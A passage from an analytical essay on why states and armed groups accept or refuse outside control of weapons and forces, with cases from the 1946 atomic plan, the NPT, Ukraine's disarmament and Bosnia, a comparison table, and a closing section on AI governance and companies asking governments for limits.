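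The American commitment to international control was also weak. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the United States should keep the weapon until somebody could enforce a ban on war. He compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Officials who expected the United States to stay ahead for many years saw little reason to give up that lead early. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and continued the negotiations mainly for propaganda, as the Soviet Union did.

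Soviet society was closed, and this would have been an obstacle even if both leaders had wanted a deal. Controls strict enough to reassure the Americans would have let foreigners travel through the country, where they could find targets for an attack and might weaken the regime. In the earlier model, the harm to the regime belongs in *d*, because it would occur even if the United States kept every promise. Greater trust in the Americans would therefore not have removed it.

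Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a clearer and better-informed process would probably still have failed. The historian Barton Bernstein argued similarly in the 1970s that neither government would take the risks the other needed it to take. This seems right for 1946, though the evidence is much thinner for the Soviet side than for the American one. A different leader could also change the policy of secrecy. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of the Soviet Union, has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites, but by then both countries had thousands of warheads and neither had to fear that the other would gain a monopoly.

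### Article 43 and the army that the United Nations never had

A less ambitious plan for shared force failed at about the same time. Under Article 43 of the United Nations Charter, signed in June 1945, members promised to make troops and bases available to the Security Council at its call, with the details to be settled in special agreements. The Council asked the military chiefs of the five permanent members to work out the principles, and in April 1947 they reported that they disagreed on many of them.

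The Soviet Union wanted each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to contribute forces of the same size and kind. The United States wanted contributions of comparable value, so that one country could send mostly ships and aircraft and another mostly soldiers. Under the Soviet proposal, the weakest member's air force and navy would have limited everybody else's contribution. The Soviet Union also wanted troops to stay in their own countries until the Council needed them and to go home soon afterwards, because it feared that the Americans would use the scheme to keep bases abroad. By 1948 the members' chiefs of staff were deadlocked, and no country has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43 of the UN Charter.

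Each permanent member of the Security Council could veto any use of the common force, so none had to fear that the Council would send it against them. They also kept nearly all of their own armed forces. They still could not agree on the force, which is another reason to doubt that Baruch's attack on the veto ruined the atomic plan. However, they had little need for a common force, because each could rely on its own army and allies. Since then, the United Nations has had to ask governments for troops case by case, and governments can withdraw them.

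### Why inspection later proved acceptable

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, relies on inspection, the method the consultants had rejected. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. The country still owns and runs its mines and reactors. This system resembles the Soviet offer of 1947 more than the American plan.

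The NPT could rely on a weaker check because it had a smaller aim. If every country had agreed to give up the bomb in 1946, a government that secretly kept a few could have threatened all the others, so even a small chance of cheating would have been very dangerous. Under the NPT, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons. A country that secretly built a few bombs would still have faced much larger arsenals, and its neighbours could look to a nuclear ally for protection.

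The burden also fell on different countries. The five nuclear powers did not have to admit inspectors, and almost all the others that joined had no bombs to give up, although Ukraine had warheads on its soil when it joined in 1994. Most, like West Germany in 1954, promised not to make weapons they did not have. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not have nuclear weapons either. They could also leave with three months' notice.

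According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. In 1946 the United States still had a lead to protect, and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up.

The consultants were nevertheless right about some weaknesses of inspection. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected nuclear programme until the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

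## Ukraine's nuclear weapons

Unlike most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ukraine had nuclear weapons to give up. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had thousands of them on its soil, the third-largest arsenal in the world. By June 1996 it had transferred all of them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money and written assurances. Russia broke the assurances in 2014 and again in 2022.

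### What Ukraine held

Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, according to *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations that followed. Of these, 46 were modern SS-24s with ten warheads each and 130 were older SS-19s with six each. Ukraine also had 44 strategic bombers with cruise missiles. Altogether it had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 tactical warheads, which are meant for shorter ranges.

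Ukraine soon had custody of the strategic weapons, but operational control stayed in Moscow. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that unlocked the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked specialists for a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch, but they could not make one work. He then shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine, who was to ignore any order from Moscow that came without it. This gave Kravchuk a veto, but it depended on the general's loyalty. In *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) debate the details of who controlled the weapons with Mariana Budjeryn, whose *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) is the fullest history of the episode.

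American officials assumed that Russians guarded the stored warheads, and learned only in autumn 1993 that Ukrainian troops were guarding them. Budjeryn's book contained a similar mistake about three central storage sites, which she has since corrected. The Russian military was not very worried, because its officers had served alongside the Ukrainians and trusted them. It had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers.

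Kyiv had less say over the tactical weapons. Kravchuk halted their transfer to Russia in March 1992, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them, but the transfers resumed within a month. In May he told reporters in Washington that about half of the weapons had left. The next day he said all of them had, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. According to Budjeryn, Ukraine's defence ministry, then still under strong Russian influence, had resumed the transfers without civilian leaders' consent.

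### What full control would have taken

To have its own deterrent, Ukraine would have had to be able to launch the weapons and maintain them. Experts disagree more about launch than maintenance. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to take over launch authority, while Russian officials regularly claimed that it was already trying. The historian Robin Möser writes that it never tried. Polina Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, thinks he wanted to explore the possibility. There is no settled estimate of how long Ukraine would have needed to take over launch authority.

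Budjeryn and Sinovets also disagree about whether all the tactical warheads had electronic locks against unauthorised use. Budjeryn wrote that they did, but Sinovets cites the Russian general in charge of warheads, who said that Russia did not finish fitting such locks until 1993. If some of the warheads in Ukraine had no locks, Ukraine might have been able to use them much sooner, which would help explain Moscow's hurry to remove them.

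Ukraine's ability to maintain the weapons is less disputed. Soon after independence, Ukrainian missile officers and officials spent a day considering what it would take to keep a nuclear force. A warhead lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many of the warheads and missiles would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. It had built the SS-24s, but the SS-19s depended on factories in Russia. It mined uranium but could not enrich it or extract plutonium, so it could not make the material for new warheads. Pifer estimates that building the missing industry would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, when Ukraine's economy was collapsing. The government never mentioned the review in public, perhaps because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position.

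### The bargain

Ukraine first renounced nuclear weapons in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic. The 1986 Chornobyl reactor disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment*, a review of Budjeryn's book, describes a second motive, the belief that Ukraine could not be truly sovereign while it hosted weapons under Moscow's command. The independence movement therefore saw the arsenal more as a way for Moscow to keep dictating to Ukraine than as protection.

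After independence, the weapons became more attractive to Ukraine because Russian politicians were claiming Crimea. Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took on Soviet obligations under START I, a treaty with the United States to reduce strategic weapons. They also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter, Kravchuk promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years.

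Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons with much less argument. Budjeryn thinks much of the difference came from each country's relations with Russia. In July 1993 Russia's parliament voted unanimously that Sevastopol, the main port in Crimea, was Russian. In September Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a deal on the warheads that collapsed almost at once. The United States, which had first met jointly with both governments in August, then took a more direct part in the talks. In November Ukraine's parliament ratified START I on conditions that would have required Ukraine to eliminate only 42 percent of its strategic warheads.

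On 14 January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a deal in Moscow. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) and private letters that the presidents exchanged promised Ukraine the following:

- Reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the strategic warheads. Russia would deliver 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to get this started.
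- Compensation for the uranium in the tactical warheads, which Russia later agreed to pay by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's debt. Yeltsin promised this privately so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same.
- At least $175 million in American money for dismantling the missiles, bombers and silos. By March 1994 the United States planned to give Ukraine $700 million in aid of all kinds.
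- Security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, once Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I was in force.

In his own letter, Kravchuk agreed that the last warheads would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he kept from the Ukrainian public. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994 in Budapest, where the four governments signed the memorandum containing the assurances. The last two trains of warheads left on 31 May 1996.

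Ukraine sent warheads while Russia sent fuel, so either country could stop if the other did. In May 1996 a quarrel over the debt nearly held up the final trains. This schedule did not solve the commitment problem for Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia could deliver fuel month by month, but it would have to keep that promise indefinitely, and Ukraine would only find out whether it did after the warheads had gone.

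### Assurances and guarantees

The *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) has six points. Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirm that they will:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the United Nations Charter;
3. not use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
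4. seek immediate action by the Security Council if Ukraine becomes the victim or target of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult with one another and Ukraine if a question arises about these commitments.

Most of these points limit only what the signatories may do. None obliges anyone to defend Ukraine or punish a country that breaks its word, so the United States and Britain were not guarantors. Russia, the country Ukraine feared most, was one of the three making the promises. It also has a veto in the UN Security Council, which the fourth point relies on to help Ukraine.

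American officials intended the assurances to add no new commitments. James Baker, the secretary of state, accepted assurances in 1992 because they would only repeat existing ones. Neither he nor his successors wanted a treaty that would have to go to the Senate, and the United States refused when Ukraine proposed a treaty on guarantees in July 1993. American officials also avoided the word "guarantee", which they used for promises to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record that the weaker English meaning applied. The Ukrainian delegation confirmed this, so Kyiv's negotiators knew they were not getting guarantees in the American sense, though a Ukrainian who read the memorandum in translation might not.

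### Was it a mistake?

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for keeping the weapons in the summer 1993 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia, because Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces and no country, including the United States, would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He also thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand its weapons to the country it feared most, so Washington should stop pressing it to. He was right that Ukraine would not get a meaningful guarantee, but it began sending its strategic warheads to Russia less than a year later.

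Some American officials had privately held similar views, until Baker's opposition settled the matter. The leading advocate in Ukraine was Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who negotiated with Russia and believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made it safer. The title of his interview with The Ukrainian Week quotes him as saying that the disarmament plan "was written in Moscow" (*Yuriy Kostenko*, 2024).

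Budjeryn's main reply is that a Ukraine which had kept the weapons "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". It would have been poorer and more isolated. Pifer doubts that it would have received the Western aid and loans of the 1990s or its 1997 partnership with NATO. Budjeryn also stresses that a new state, short of money and seeking recognition, would have found it hard to defy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* quotes her calling the treaty "too comprehensive a regime" for Ukraine to challenge.

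Trying to keep the weapons might also have started a war much earlier. When Kravchuk suspended the tactical transfers in 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations", according to an American intelligence report that Sinovets cites. In Fearon's terms, Ukraine would have been the rising side, so Russia would have had a strong reason to attack after Ukraine announced its intention but before it could fire the weapons. Mearsheimer's deterrent would have taken years to build, and it could have protected Ukraine only if the country survived until then.

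The disagreement is largely about *p* in the earlier model, Ukraine's chances in a conflict if it kept the weapons. If the weapons would never have worked, giving them up did not weaken Ukraine militarily, and it should have taken the aid even without trusting Russia. With *b* at 0.1, *d* at zero, *x* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, Ukraine needed to be only 25 percent sure that Russia would keep its promise if a working deterrent would have raised its chances from 0.2 to 0.4, but 75 percent sure if it would have raised them to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who distrust Russia equally could disagree about the decision.

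Russia broke the memorandum's first two points when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The promise did not restrain Russia once its leaders wanted to break it. These attacks are not evidence that the United States and Britain broke their own promises, since neither had agreed to fight. Ukraine had made little use of the memorandum before 2014. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* notes that Kyiv did not invoke it in a 2003 dispute over an island, or in 2013, when Russian trade sanctions seemed to be the coercion that the third point forbids.

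The invasions are weaker evidence that the arsenal would have protected Ukraine. The warheads it had in 1991 would have expired long before 2014, and nobody knows how Russia or the West would have treated Ukraine if it had spent two decades replacing them. In the early 1990s, few people in Kyiv expected a major Russian attack. But Pifer concedes that Ukraine might well have decided differently if its leaders had taken that danger seriously.

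Russia's arsenal is better evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners. Budjeryn and Sinovets argue that fear of escalation kept American troops out of the war. But this protection has limits, since Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent its army into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa gave up nuclear weapons at about the same time without asking anyone to protect it. It had secretly built six bombs and started on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989, and engineers had dismantled them by the time the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He did not admit that they had existed until March 1993. Inspectors then had to check whether the remaining uranium matched the production records.

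Unlike Ukraine, South Africa had full control of its bombs, but it no longer faced an enemy they could help against. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and no neighbour could match South Africa's army. In the model, *p′* was therefore almost as high as *p*. South Africa's leaders wanted to end the country's isolation, and some historians suspect that they also did not want the coming majority government to inherit the bomb. Giving up the bombs was easier for South Africa to reverse, because it kept the uranium and the people who knew how to use it. Ukraine had experts but could not make new bomb material, and it bordered Russia.

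### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The failure of 1994 has shaped what Ukraine now asks for. When a reporter asked President Volodymyr Zelensky in October 2026 whether Kyiv could trust new American commitments, he said Ukraine had given up "everything that guaranteed" its security, according to 24hod.sk's *Nie ďalšie Budapeštianske memorandum* (2026). He wants Congress to vote on a detailed American guarantee modelled on Article 5 of NATO's treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. LB.ua's *Зеленський про гарантії безпеки від США* (2026) reports that he would combine this with NATO membership and guarantees from a group of European countries with American support, all resting on a strong Ukrainian army.

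A vote of Congress would give Ukraine the formal commitment that American officials avoided in the 1990s, and would make it more embarrassing for a later president to break it. But it would not force that president to fight, as even Article 5 of the NATO treaty lets each ally decide what action is necessary.

Whether security guarantees should come before a peace deal is also in dispute. In December 2025 American envoys in Berlin offered "Article Five-like" guarantees, which officials said would go to the Senate. But in November 2026, after meeting Vladimir Putin, President Trump said that "we got to get a deal first". Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), an opinion article, objects that Ukraine would have to settle its borders before learning what would protect them. Ukraine was in a better position in 1994, when it still held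 many of its warheads as it received the assurances.

Russia also wants Ukraine to limit the size of its army, which would mean giving up part of another means of protecting itself. This is probably the hardest demand for Zelensky to accept, because the army is the only part of his plan that would still protect Ukraine if none of the guarantors came to its aid. But Ukraine cannot pay for the army alone, so he is also asking foreign governments to promise funding.

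## What separated acceptance from refusal

Ukraine gave up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal for fuel, money and written assurances, while the Bosnian Serb leaders refused to give up a regional police force for a path into the European Union. The amount of destructive power at stake does not determine whether an actor accepts outside control. The table below compares the seven cases on other factors, with separate rows for Bosnia's army and its police. Its entries are rough judgements, and the rows for civil wars and the EDC each include both acceptances and refusals.

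| Case | Everyday use | Weight in a last resort | Ease of verification | Reversibility | Share in the new command | Order of steps | Guarantor | Reward | Coercion | Outcome at first, and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia's army | Low | Moderate | Easy | Moderate | Seat with a veto | Shared command, then merger | NATO, then EU troops | NATO's partnership | Heavy | Accepted; still one army twenty years on |
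| Bosnia's police | Daily | Moderate | Easy | Low | Seats without a veto | Full merger first, smaller demands later | EU troops | EU agreement, with membership far off | Moderate | Refused; still separate |
| Northern Ireland (IRA weapons) | Low after the ceasefire | Moderate | Hard | Low for guns, high for home-made bombs | Seats on the Policing Board | Inspection, partial disposal, then the rest | None | A place in government | Moderate | Accepted slowly; has lasted |
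| Armies after civil wars | Varies | Very high | Moderate | High where whole units join | Varies; half each in Burundi | Varies; disputed in Sudan | Foreign troops in some cases | Pay and posts | Varies; heavy in Syria | Mixed; peace in Burundi, war in Sudan |
| American militias | Regular | High in 1787, low today | Easy | High at first, low today | States chose the officers | Small steps over two centuries | None | Common defence, later federal money | Little in 1787, war in 1861 | Accepted in part; mostly federal today |
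| EDC | Low in Europe | High for France, none for West Germany | Easy | Low | Votes, with a veto on some matters | One large step | NATO, without a firm British promise | End of occupation, for West Germany | Moderate | Four countries accepted and France refused; still no common army |
| 1946 atomic plan | None | Very high | Hard in a closed country | Low for secrets, higher for know-how | Seats, without a veto over penalties | Uranium survey first, bombs last | None | An end to the arms race | Little | Refused; most countries later accepted inspection |
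| Ukraine's warheads | None | Uncertain | Easy | Very low | None | Warheads for fuel, in instalments | None | Fuel, debt relief and aid | Moderate | Accepted; Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |

### The capability itself

Everyday use is the clearest difference between Bosnia's army and its police. It also helps to explain what governments left out of other bargains. The EDC treaty let its members keep their police and their colonial forces, and the American states kept the militias that they called on in local emergencies. Outside the civil wars, no actor in these cases willingly gave up a force that it used from day to day. (Northern Ireland's unionists lost the police force they identified with, but London made that decision.)

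The atomic bomb fits this pattern worst. Neither superpower needed it to govern, yet the United States would not give it up before controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build one. An actor that rarely uses a capability has one less reason to refuse outside control, but it may still refuse, as France did with its army, because the capability would matter enormously as a last resort.

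Cost also seems to have encouraged acceptance. Ukraine would have needed billions of dollars to maintain its warheads, and Bosnia could not afford its armies, whereas merging Bosnia's police would have raised the wage bill. But expense did not deter the Soviet Union, which wanted the bomb badly enough to pay for it while much of the country lay in ruins. Cost probably matters most to owners who already doubt that the capability is worth having.

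Actors gave up capabilities more readily when they had never fully controlled them. Moscow held the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles, and West Germany had no army of its own when it agreed to put its future soldiers under the EDC. The French, the Americans, the Soviet Union, Sudan's generals and the Republika Srpska (in the case of its police) all refused to surrender capabilities they did control. But full control did not rule out acceptance. In the case of Bosnia's army, the Republika Srpska gave up troops it commanded, and South Africa gave up bombs it fully controlled. The pattern is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, since an actor gives up little when it surrenders something it cannot fully use.

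Ease of verification explains only some of these outcomes. It helped in Ukraine, where both sides could count the warheads on each train, and the difficulty of inspecting a closed country helped defeat the 1946 plan. But the IRA completed its disarmament although nobody could prove it had handed over everything, and France rejected a common army even though tanks and barracks are easy to count.

Being able to check easily whether the promise it got in return was kept also did not help Ukraine enforce it. Anyone could see that Russia had seized Crimea, but no country was obliged to defend Ukraine.

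### The terms of the handover

Equal treatment explains some of the cases but not others. Both of Bosnia's entities lost their armies, and each of Burundi's two main ethnic groups got half of the new army. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan, which would have revealed its uranium mines while the United States went on making bombs. West Germany is the hardest case to explain this way, because in 1954 it accepted limits on its weapons that most of its neighbours did not share. Most of the world later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their bombs, while the EDC treaty ruled out discrimination between members and failed. Actors seem to tolerate unequal terms that forbid them something they do not have, but are much less willing to give up something that a rival keeps.

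A veto over the new command made the Bosnian army merger much safer for the Serbs, and the American states had some protection because they chose the militia's officers. Seats without a veto offer less protection. The Republika Srpska turned down such seats on a police board when outsiders offered them. Sinn Féin accepted similar seats, but it had no police force to give up in exchange. The United Nations force planned under Article 43 fits this pattern worst, since each of the five permanent members of the Security Council had a veto over its use, yet they could not agree to create it. Vetoes also make the shared force less useful. The Serb member's veto, which helped create Bosnia's army, also helped keep it out of the crisis of 2025.

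Small steps worked in Northern Ireland, in Ukraine, with Bosnia's army and, over a much longer period, with the American militias. The 1946 plan also had stages, but the Soviet Union would have faced its main risk early. Bosnia's police plan was scaled back over nearly two years, but the Republika Srpska still did not accept it. Small steps appear to work best when both sides give something up at each step, as when Ukraine sent warheads to Russia and Russia sent reactor fuel in return.

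The evidence that a settled timetable mattered is weaker. Ukraine's last warheads left a day before the deadline, and Bosnia's single army formed on schedule, while in Sudan the army and the RSF went to war after failing to agree on whether to merge over two years or ten. But Syria's government and the Kurdish-led SDF agreed on a deadline, and fighting broke out within days of its passing because they had not settled how the SDF would join the army. The American states had no timetable, yet most of their military power eventually passed to the federal government. Parties that already agree on the substance can easily set a date, so a timetable may be more a sign of agreement than a cause of it.

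Most of the successful bargains included a reward that depended on acceptance. West Germany was to regain its sovereignty, Sinn Féin returned to government, Ukraine got fuel and aid, and Bosnia joined NATO's partnership. The EU also said that its agreement with Bosnia depended on police reform, but the Republika Srpska refused. Its politicians rightly doubted that the EU would hold out, and Bosnia got the agreement in 2008 with the local police forces intact. The successful rewards also came sooner and went more directly to the people whose consent was needed.

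Walter's work on civil wars suggests adding a guarantor to these conditions. Yet the IRA and Ukraine, two of the clearest cases of acceptance in the table, both disarmed without one. After disarming, the IRA still had supporters, a political party and the knowledge to make bombs. Ukraine had none of these advantages against Russia, and its later history is the best argument in these cases for a guarantor. The presence of a guarantor may therefore be a better sign of whether a bargain is safe than of whether an actor will accept it.

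### Riker and the shared military threat

Two older theories address a narrower question: why independent states merge into one. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations begin as bargains between leaders. In a passage quoted in *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994), he says the leaders who offer the bargain want to "expand their territorial control", usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for their own aggression. Volden's *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (2004) also describes Riker's founders as politicians with expansionist and military concerns. By 1975 Riker also counted internal threats, according to anonymous study notes on adambrown.info.

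The American states fit Riker's condition only loosely, though they should be its best example. Harvey judges that the outside threat to their existence had largely gone by the 1780s. Riker's defenders could point to the British troops who still held forts on the northern frontier, or to Shays' Rebellion as an internal threat. But if foreign threats, internal threats and chances for aggression all count, few states at any time would fail to meet the condition.

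Germany shows the same difficulty. In Harvey's account, the southern German states faced no constant common enemy before unification, and several were friendly with Austria and France. They joined Prussia's new empire during the 1870–71 war against France, and Riker could count that war as either a threat or an opportunity.

Volden reports that Riker also considered the United States politically centralised from its founding. Harvey scores its military integration at an average of only 1.5 out of 4 between 1789 and 1861. Both can be right, because the states gave Congress the power to tax and to raise an army while keeping forces of their own. Whatever danger they felt persuaded them to create a stronger government but not to disband their militias.

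The EDC is the more revealing test because its six members faced a common threat from the Soviet Union but did not form a union. This is consistent with Riker's view that a threat is necessary but not sufficient. But it supports the complaint in *Alliances Versus Federations* that he did not ask why states respond to some threats by federating and to others by forming an alliance. The western Europeans already had an alliance in NATO. The notes on adambrown.info make the related criticism that tests of Riker's theory should also include threatened states that did not federate.

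Rector (2012) argues in *Federations* that states can usually get the benefits of cooperation more easily from an alliance or a customs union, and that they federate when looser cooperation would leave some of them open to extortion by their partners. This describes France in 1950 rather well. It feared a German national army inside an alliance, so it proposed a common army under shared institutions. The theory is less able to explain 1954, when France rejected that army and accepted a German one within the alliance. By then Britain had promised to keep troops on the continent and West Germany had accepted limits on its weapons. These commitments protected France against its new ally with a much smaller loss of autonomy than federation would have required.

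Joseph Parent, another political scientist, has a stricter version of the threat theory. Schwartz (2019) reports in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* that Parent thinks states unite when an outside danger is intense, has no foreseeable end and threatens all of them equally. This fits the EDC's failure better than Riker's version does, because the Soviet danger had eased by 1954 and France feared West Germany as well as the Soviet Union. But Schwartz objects that Parent left out valid cases of voluntary union, including the merger of Egypt and Syria in the United Arab Republic, and argues that internal threats and leaders' personal interests can also bring about a union. The merger is still a relevant case even though it lasted only from 1958 to 1961, when Syrian officers seized power and withdrew Syria, because Parent's theory is about why states unite.

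Riker did not claim to explain the remaining cases. The Bosnian Serbs, the IRA and Ukraine all gave up means of protection without sharing an enemy with the other side, and in two of these cases the other side was the enemy. The parties to the 1946 plan faced a common danger, the bomb itself, but had no common enemy. A shared military threat often seems to lead governments to consider a merger, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will complete one.

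### Deutsch and prior community

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues asked how some groups of countries had stopped expecting war with one another. They started from the relationship between the peoples rather than from their enemies. They called such a group a security community. It is "amalgamated" if the members have merged under one government, as in the United States, and "pluralistic" if they remain separate states.

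As Harvey summarises them, Deutsch's conditions for an amalgamated community include:

- compatible political and religious values, a distinctive way of life and a sense of "us";
- an expectation of economic and other gains, backed by strong growth and increasingly capable government;
- dense communication, shared institutions and people who move freely between the members;
- a broader elite, with links between the elites of different members;
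- behaviour that the members can predict in one another.

The American states met many of these conditions. They shared a language and political traditions and had recently fought a war together. The EDC's members had much less in common, yet four parliaments voted to merge their armies with those of former enemies less than ten years after the Second World War. Bosnia merged three wartime armies without much sense of "us", though under foreign supervision. The Dutch provinces, one of Harvey's cases, were divided by religion and local interests when they united against Spain in 1579. A historian he quotes describes their union as a defensive alliance that did not grow out of Dutch national feeling, which developed later.

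Community was not enough either. Swiss reformers spent years promoting a national identity through cultural and shooting societies, but the cantons still had their own militias and fought a civil war in 1847. Iraq's Kurds shared an identity and a dangerous enemy in Baghdad. Their two main parties agreed to merge their administrations in 2006, but did not announce a single army until November 2009. In the 1860s the German states had a customs parliament and growing national feeling, but southern members used the parliament to block closer political union.

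Deutsch's theory better explains what happened after the EDC failed. He found that amalgamated communities broke up more often than pluralistic ones, sometimes violently. Western Europe became a pluralistic community. France and Germany stopped preparing to fight each other, although each had its own army. A sense of community can therefore make a merger both easier to accept and less necessary.

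### The limits of eight rows

With only eight rows in the table, a condition can easily appear to explain the outcomes by luck. Suppose ten conditions had nothing to do with acceptance, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each row. The chance that a given condition would match the outcome in at least seven of the eight rows is 9 in 256, or about 3.5 percent. But the chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 30 percent.

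The cases are also far from a random sample. Historians have studied them because they were dramatic or because they failed, and quieter handovers have attracted less attention. In 1990, for example, West Germany absorbed what was left of East Germany's army with comparatively little dispute. The sample also lacks proposals that nobody dared to make. Even specialists choose different cases, which can change how well a theory appears to fit. Harvey leaves out the union of Sweden and Norway, which Deutsch included, because it does not meet Harvey's definition of a voluntary merger with some military integration.

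The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, owners will often take money for capabilities that are hard to use. Comparisons within one country help a little to separate them. Kikic rules out the legitimacy of the foreign officials and the weakness of Bosnia's institutions as explanations for why only one of the two reforms succeeded, because both were much the same for the army and the police. But several other conditions differed between the two.

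Some actors accepted under pressure, so their consent is weak evidence of what would persuade an actor that could comfortably refuse. The Republika Srpska voted to give up its army after dismissals and sanctions. Ukraine agreed to give up its warheads when it was nearly bankrupt and bordered a much stronger country that wanted them. The SDF agreed to enter the Syrian army as a few brigades after losing most of its territory.

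How a case is classified also depends on the date chosen. The American states had kept most of their military power in 1800 and lost most of it by 1933. Bosnia's police reform looked like a modest success in October 2005, when the parties accepted the EU's principles, and like a failure three years later. Ukraine's disarmament was a success for almost twenty years. Forces that appear fully merged can also separate again. Harvey scores the integration of Yugoslavia's forces at 3.92 out of 4 for 1945 to 1968, 2.33 for 1969 to 1990, and 0.4 for the last year before the country's wars.

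### Ranking the conditions

The order below reflects how well the evidence supports each condition as a reason for acceptance. A condition near the bottom may still matter in a particular negotiation.

1. **Rare everyday use.** Bosnia offers the closest comparison in the table, and the exceptions in the EDC treaty and the American constitution support it independently. Daily use is a good predictor of refusal. Rare use is a weaker predictor of acceptance because of the atomic bomb.
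2. **Control that was already incomplete.** Ukraine and West Germany are strong examples from very different situations. However, both were also offered large rewards, and Bosnia's army shows that an owner with full control can accept.
3. **A reward that only acceptance brings.** It appears in most of the acceptances, and the EU's weak conditionality in Bosnia is a useful contrast. It usually came together with pressure, which makes its separate effect uncertain.
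4. **A veto or a real share in command.** The evidence from Bosnia's army is good, but the Serb veto cannot be separated from the army's rare use. Ukraine accepted without any share.
5. **A believable guarantor.** Walter's figures for civil wars are the best statistics available on any of these conditions. They measure whether settlements lasted, though, and two of the clearest acceptances had no guarantor.
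6. **Small steps.** Four cases support them, but the 1946 plan and Bosnia's police show that dividing up an unacceptable bargain does not make it acceptable.
7. **High cost.** Ukraine and Bosnia's army fit well. The Soviet bomb programme is a serious exception.
8. **Equal treatment.** Burundi's quotas support it, while West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty show that actors with little to lose will accept unequal terms.
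9. **Ease of verification.** The 1946 plan suggests that it matters for weapons of which a hidden handful could be decisive. The IRA disarmed without it and France refused despite it.
10. **A settled timetable.** The evidence is weakest here, because agreement on a date so often follows from agreement on everything else.

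## How AI compares with armies, police and bombs

How well the ten conditions fit AI depends on who would hand control to whom. Debates about shared control often confuse three transfers of control, each of which puts a different actor's autonomy at stake.

### Three transfers

When a company yields control to its own government, its autonomy is at stake, but it has little means of defending that autonomy. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a speculative note for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and rosehadshar (2026) point out that a government starts with far more hard power than any company. The government can monitor the company and take it over by force.

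Some AI companies have asked for limits. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits the same day (republished in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A company may fear its rivals more than its government, and a limit that applies to every company barely weakens it against those rivals. David Sacks, a White House adviser, suspects that large companies want rules because they can afford to comply and small ones cannot.

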